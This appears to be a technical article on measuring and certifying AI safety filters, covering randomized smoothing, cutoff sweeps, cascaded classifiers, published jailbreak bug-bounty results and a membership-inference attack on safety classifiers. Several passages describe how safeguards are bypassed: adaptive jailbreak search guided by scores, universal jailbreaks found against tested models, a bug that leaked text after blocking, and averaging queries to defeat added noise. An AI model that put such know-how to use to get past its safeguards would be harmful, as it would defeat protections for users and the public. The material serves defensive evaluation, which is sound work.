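The derivation assumes nothing about $f$. The function $f$ may contain jumps, lookup tables or random choices, because only the share of copies that get each answer matters, and this share changes gradually as the cloud of copies moves.

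With noise of 0.25, the toy filter blocks (1, 0.5) with probability 0.952. The certified radius is 0.25 × 1.664, or 0.416, which equals the exact distance because the toy filter's boundary is a straight line, the worst case in the proof. The filter with two conditions blocks 78.2% of noisy copies, and its certified radius is 0.194, slightly less than the smoothed filter's true distance of 0.197. Cohen and colleagues prove that no method can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

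### The cost of a finite sample

An auditor rarely knows $p$ exactly and has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the majority answer, then a larger, separate sample to calculate a lower limit for $p$ with 99.9% confidence. If that limit is below one half, they certify nothing. For the toy filter, when the sample reflects the true block rate, the radius grows with the sample as follows:

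| Noisy copies | Lower limit for $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.845 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.927 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.945 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.950 | 0.41 |

Certifying a larger radius takes far more copies. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the certified radius is only about 3.8 times the noise level, and a million copies raise this to 4.3. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so an auditor who certifies 1,000 inputs should allow for about one error.

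In the 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. A language model that needed one second per answer would take almost 28 hours to process that many copies of one prompt. Ordinary use needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, the smoothed ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, but it gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could alter an input to produce a close vote, so a smoothed safety filter needs a safe default for these cases.

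More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to limit this loss of accuracy. With noise of 0.25, the smoothed classifier labeled 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and it labeled 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With noise of 1.0, its accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of all photographs had a certified radius of at least 3.

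### What a smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed system. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats verifying the original classifier as a separate task, and a small fault in the toy filter shows why. If a bug lets through every request with $x_1$ between 0.90 and 0.91, the original filter fails at a distance of 0.09 from (1, 0.5). But only about 1.5% of noisy copies land in that range, so the blocked share drops slightly to 0.937 and the certified radius is still 0.38. A company can rely on that radius only if its product takes the majority vote.

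The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Gaussian smoothing uses straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all inputs. For an ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 values, changing every value by one brightness level out of 255 gives a distance of 1.5. Nobody would notice this change, but a certified radius of 0.5 doesn't cover it.

Text has no natural straight-line distance. SmoothLLM, the jailbreak defence that Robey helped develop, alters characters instead of adding Gaussian noise, so the radius formula doesn't apply to it. An auditor could add Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent the words, but the certificate would cover only small changes to those numbers, and replacing one word with a synonym may change them much more.

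### Language models and expert routing

The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition show how far exact proofs can be applied to text. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them, for example to recognise users who ask whether they are talking to a machine. The test's developers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box containing the resulting numbers, and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, each within 20 seconds, and found failures in 61% of them.

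A failure inside a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A proof covers only the small network and the box, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box. The developers suggest using such verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems. This is realistic because the filter can stay small even when the model behind it is huge.

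Proofs about transformers, the design behind most language models, are at an earlier stage. The competition's small vision transformers have two or three layers, and their developers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 project aimed at verifying large GPT models.

Routing also makes proofs harder. One set of problems in the competition comes from database software in which a first network chooses which of several others to run, as a router chooses experts. The developers found that verification tools didn't support this switch or made it inconvenient to use, so they trained one larger network to replace them all. Proofs about the larger network don't apply to the original software.

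For a mixture-of-experts model, an exact method would need yes-or-no variables for every expert, token and layer. OLMoE chooses 8 of 64 experts, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations for one token in one layer. A proof can avoid these variables if bound propagation shows that every router score moves by less than half the margin, because the selection then can't change within the limit. The model with frozen selection behaves exactly like the real one there, so the proof can ignore the unselected experts. With the margins that Felicio measured, the bounds on each score would have to be tighter than 0.04 nats at a typical selection, and even tighter where the margin is smaller.

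## Measuring a safety pipeline with cutoffs and refusals

Proofs currently cover small components, so the owner of a language-model service has to measure how the rest behaves. Such a service might have four stages. An input filter scores each request and blocks it if the score reaches a cutoff. The language model answers the requests that pass, or generates its own refusal. An output filter scores the answer, and a refusal step replaces blocked text with a fixed message. An outside tester may see only that message, but the owner can record what happened at every stage.

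For each request, the log should contain every stage's score, cutoff and decision, and the versions of the model and filters. Two requests that pass the toy filter may have scored 0.10 and 0.49, and only the scores show that the second was nearly blocked. The owner can also use a filter's logged scores to calculate which requests it would have blocked at a different cutoff, without rerunning it.

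Output filters need a longer record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output filter from the AI company Anthropic that updates its score after every token and stops the answer as soon as the score crosses the cutoff. The decision therefore depends on the highest score so far. Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 average only 0.225, but a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 stops the answer at the third token. In normal operation the log ends there, so it can show what a lower cutoff would have blocked but not what a higher one would have let through. To find that out, the owner needs test runs in which the filter keeps scoring but doesn't stop the answer.

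### Sweeping the cutoff

A cutoff sweep recalculates the decisions at a series of cutoffs and counts two kinds of error: harmful requests that the filter passes and harmless requests that it blocks. Suppose the owner runs the toy filter on 200 requests labelled harmful and 10,000 labelled harmless. The last two columns apply the measured rates to a service that receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful.

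| Cutoff | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Missed per day | Wrongly blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 (2%) | 800 (8%) | 2 | 80,000 |
| 0.4 | 10 (5%) | 300 (3%) | 5 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 20 (10%) | 100 (1%) | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 44 (22%) | 30 (0.3%) | 22 | 3,000 |
| 0.7 | 80 (40%) | 10 (0.1%) | 40 | 1,000 |

Harmful requests are so rare that more than 99% of the requests blocked at a cutoff of 0.5 are harmless. Each day, lowering the cutoff to 0.4 would block five more harmful requests and 20,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each kind of error does, which the sweep doesn't measure.

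The measured rates are also uncertain. If the pipeline misses 20 of 200 harmful requests, its true miss rate could be from about 6% to 15%. The owner should choose the cutoff on one set of requests and report the error rates on another, because a cutoff chosen for its good results on one set will usually do worse on new requests.

With two filters, the owner has to test the cutoffs in combination. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of input and output cutoffs and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false refusals. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They could refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single-question conversations, and add at most 5 percentage points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound risky.

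A filter with an acceptable average error rate can still block most harmless prompts from some groups of users. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open input filter from the startup Astroware AI, with a separate cutoff for each category of harm. On English tests, the smaller of its two versions flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. But it flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. A sweep should therefore report both error rates for each language and each category of harm.

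Wrong labels can distort the sweep too. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men. They attributed only 3% of the apparent false alarms to labelling errors. Correcting the labels lowered the miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. However, the reviewers applied the filter's own rules and looked only at its apparent errors, so the corrections could only improve its results. An independent reviewer should also check a sample of the cases the filter seemed to get right.

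### How an early refusal hides later stages

When the input filter blocks a request, the model and the output filter never process it. Suppose the owner sends 1,000 harmful requests through the whole pipeline:

| Stage | Requests received | Stopped | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Model's own refusals | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Output filter | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The pipeline as a whole misses 0.5%, but this run is weak evidence of how well the output filter works. The filter stopped 15 of 20 answers, which is compatible with a true rate between 51% and 91%. Those 20 answers are also unusual, because they come from requests that got past both the input filter and the model. If a software update weakened the input filter, the owner wouldn't know how many of the extra harmful answers the output filter would catch.

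Each stage therefore needs a test of its own, in an isolated environment:

- Send labelled requests to the input filter and record the scores.
- Send the same requests straight to the model and judge its answers.
- Give the output filter stored harmful and harmless answers, including some from a model without safety training.
- Trigger the refusal step and check that no blocked text reaches the user.

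The owner then tests the stages together. In one run, all the filters score every request but block nothing, which shows how often several of them miss the same request. In a final run, all the filters block as they would in normal use.

The refusal step needs its own test because a service can fail to carry out a filter's correct decision. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Some services pass blocked requests to another model, so their owners have to test that model's answers as well. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's service redirects it to the model Opus 4.8.

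Sharma and colleagues measured what each stage contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts human testers tried. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the earlier stages. It could stop a larger or smaller share of harmful answers in general.

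The same prompts succeeded only 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, so most of them wouldn't have produced a sufficiently harmful answer even without safeguards. The final figure of 0.5% is about 3% of that 16%, which means about 3% of the potentially successful attacks still worked.

### When two filters miss the same requests

Suppose one filter misses 5% of harmful requests, another misses 10%, and the service blocks a request if either filter flags it. Multiplying the rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.5%, but this is correct only if the errors are independent. If the second filter misses every request that the first one misses, together they still miss 5%. For miss rates $a$ and $b$,

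$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the combined rate from 0.5% to 1.15%, and 0.3 raises it to about 2.5%. The owner can measure the combined rate directly by running both filters on the same harmful requests and counting those that both miss. Among 1,000 requests, independence predicts about five.

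The combined rate also depends on the rule that joins the filters. In this table, the filters wrongly flag 1% and 2% of harmless requests:

| Rule | Harmful missed, if independent | Possible range | Harmless blocked, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags | 0.5% | 0–5% | 2.98% | 2–3% |
| Block only if both flag | 14.5% | 10–15% | 0.02% | 0–1% |

Services use the rule in the second row to save computation. A first filter screens all traffic, and a second, which uses more computation, checks only what the first flags. The first filter needs a low cutoff, because the second can't catch anything it doesn't receive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade, built at Anthropic. Its first filter uses about a third as much computation as the second and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. The average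 computation per request is therefore about 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times what it would take to run the second filter on everything.

In a later version, the first filter is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the language model's own internal values. It needs almost no extra compute because the model has already calculated those values. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, which lowered the average compute to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. For those requests, the final score combines the probe's score (55%) and the second filter's (45%).

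Combining the probe with a separate filter stopped more attacks than combining two separate filters. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe and the filter making less similar errors, since their scores on attack attempts were less strongly correlated than those of the two filters. That correlation covers all attempts, not just the missed ones, so an owner should still count the attacks that both the probe and the filter miss. The owner can also run the filter on a random sample of the traffic that the probe cleared, to find harmful requests that the probe would never pass on to it.

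### Zero failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the owner draws 3,000 harmful test requests at random and the pipeline stops all of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 3,000 trials, this is 0.0998%, or about one failure in 1,000. The limit is approximately $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even a 0.1% failure rate is high if an attacker can keep trying, because 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

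The calculation assumes that whoever judges the results notices every failure. If the judge overlooks half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The trials must also be new to the system. If the owner fixes a failure and reruns the same 3,000 requests, a clean result shows only that the fix works on those requests.

The limit applies to requests drawn in the same way as the test requests. An adaptive tester instead chooses each request after studying the earlier replies. Suppose a request gets through only if all 17 yes-or-no choices about its wording are right. One random request in 131,072 gets through, so 3,000 random trials have a 98% chance of finding nothing. A tester who sees a score that improves with each right choice can find the right choices one at a time, in about 18 queries, and then reuse the successful request. The decision-only searches described earlier can adapt in the same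 way, though they usually need more queries.

### Fixed prompts, automated search and human testers

Each of the usual ways to test a pipeline misses failures that another can find:

| Method | What it covers | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Known attacks and ordinary requests, identical for every version | One run per prompt | New attacks |
| Automated search | Many variations of an attack, adapted to the system's replies | From dozens of queries to millions | Attacks that the search program can't construct |
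| Human testers | New strategies, and faults in the surrounding software | Up to thousands of hours of work | Anything beyond the testers' skill, time or motivation |

Fixed prompt sets are the best way to compare versions of a system, because every version receives the same prompts. They become less useful once developers train filters on similar material. Sharma and colleagues therefore held out 5,681 attack prompts built with techniques they had left out of the training data.

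Human testing costs far more. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first programme, mainly for results, which works out to about $20 for each estimated hour of work. Human testers exposed the error that released text after a block, which a fixed test that recorded only the filter's decisions would have missed.

A practical schedule is to run the fixed set after every change, automated search before each release, and human tests when the design changes. Measuring false refusals requires ordinary traffic instead of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. The rate of false refusals would be at most 0.05%, and could be lower because some of the flagged requests may really have been harmful.

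### Results for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because developers generate the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In the main public tests, testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject area. Such a jailbreak could help a novice at every step of making a complex weapon, whereas a single bad answer may help little.

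For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each successful report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

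None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the graders required the full level of detail, no report answered more than five. The level of detail the graders require is itself a cutoff, so the owner should test a range of values for it too.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that covered only chemical weapons and had far fewer false refusals, but they tested it only with automated attacks. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate (about 19 of 5,000 conversations) and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the improved method covered the prototype's wider list of topics,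 it refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is the fairer figure to compare with 44%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues ran new rounds with eight questions and found more weaknesses. They counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it answered more than five questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The table compares four designs, with 95% ranges calculated from the published counts on the assumption that attempts are independent.

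| Design | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk failures found | Failures per 1,000 attempts (95% range) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two filters | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
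| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because the ranges overlap. If the designs in the first and last rows had the same true failure rate, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the newer one about 15% of the time. The designs also protected different language models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds.

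The attempts weren't independent either. The last design faced 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, about one every 30 seconds, so many of them were probably small variations or came from scripts. The real uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the ranges show.

The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, with its cutoffs set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

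Bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two filters, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bug bounty that finds no universal jailbreak therefore does not show that attackers can't find one. Across these tests, bypasses often made the guarded model's answers less accurate, though the size of the loss varied widely.

### Expert hours and cost to break

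The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they have found one in every system they have tested. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The faster jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the slower one required a new attack.

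A good result in one subject doesn't carry over to others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The developers had built extra safeguards for biology. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on which attacks the team already knows. A report should therefore state the testers' experience, tools and prior knowledge of the system, as well as the hours.

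Another measure is the cost of a successful attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four models under identical conditions. Testers tried to make each model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but failed with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The identical conditions make this comparison fairer than comparing hours from separate studies. The two models that resisted may still be vulnerable to a different method or a larger budget.

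Test results can also go out of date before anyone uses them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking the final setup. An owner should repeat at least part of the test on the exact configuration that users will get.

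Fixing a known bypass can increase false refusals. In July 2026, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a bypass. According to Poireault, Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't predict how well the filter will stop a new one.

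### Privacy of the training examples near a boundary

Developers sometimes train safety filters on sensitive conversations, such as those with people in distress. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, studied whether an outsider can tell that a particular conversation was in a filter's training data. The attacker already has a copy of the conversation and its correct label, so the attack doesn't reconstruct the text. But confirming that someone's conversation helped train a distress detector could reveal something private about them.

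The attacker needs the filter's scores and a reference filter trained on similar data. For a conversation $x$ with the label $y$, the test calculates

$$\log f(x)_y - \log f_{\text{ref}}(x)_y,$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the probability that the audited filter gives to the correct label, and $f_{\text{ref}}(x)_y$ is the reference filter's. A large difference suggests that the audited filter memorised the example. With an easy conversation, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.98, a difference of 0.01. With a difficult one that was in the training data, they might be 0.90 and 0.55, a difference of 0.49.

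Hughes and colleagues therefore focused on difficult conversations. They trained a third filter on separate data and selected the examples for which it gave the correct label the lowest probability. Their "boundary" examples can therefore include conversations that this filter confidently mislabeled, as well as those that scored close to a cutoff.

For a filter that detects users who may need emotional support, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations labelled as distress, while wrongly identifying 5% of conversations from outside the training data. Random guessing would identify 5% of the training conversations at that error rate. The attack found 3.5 times as many as the standard attack, which was barely better than guessing. The 19% applies only to the selected difficult conversations, not the whole training set. The study trained its own filters on public datasets, so its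 results don't measure leaks from any company's product.

Removing the risky examples beforehand looks difficult, because Hughes and colleagues found no significant difference in content between them and other examples. Adding random noise to the filter's scores made the attack less successful. They measured its success as the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random outside one, which is 50% for guessing. Small amounts of noise lowered this chance by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced accuracy by less than one point. A larger amount lowered the chance from 87% to 70% for the smallest model. However, if the service draws fresh noise for every query, an attacker can repeat a query and average the replies. Averaging 100 replies reduces the noise to a tenth of its original size.

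Doubling a small training set with exact copies raised the same measure by 11 points, while doubling it with paraphrases lowered the measure by 8 points and improved the filter's accuracy. An owner can also withhold the scores this attack needs by returning only decisions to users, though other attacks may work without the scores. The detailed logs needed for a cutoff sweep contain both these scores and users' conversations, so they need the same access controls as the training data.
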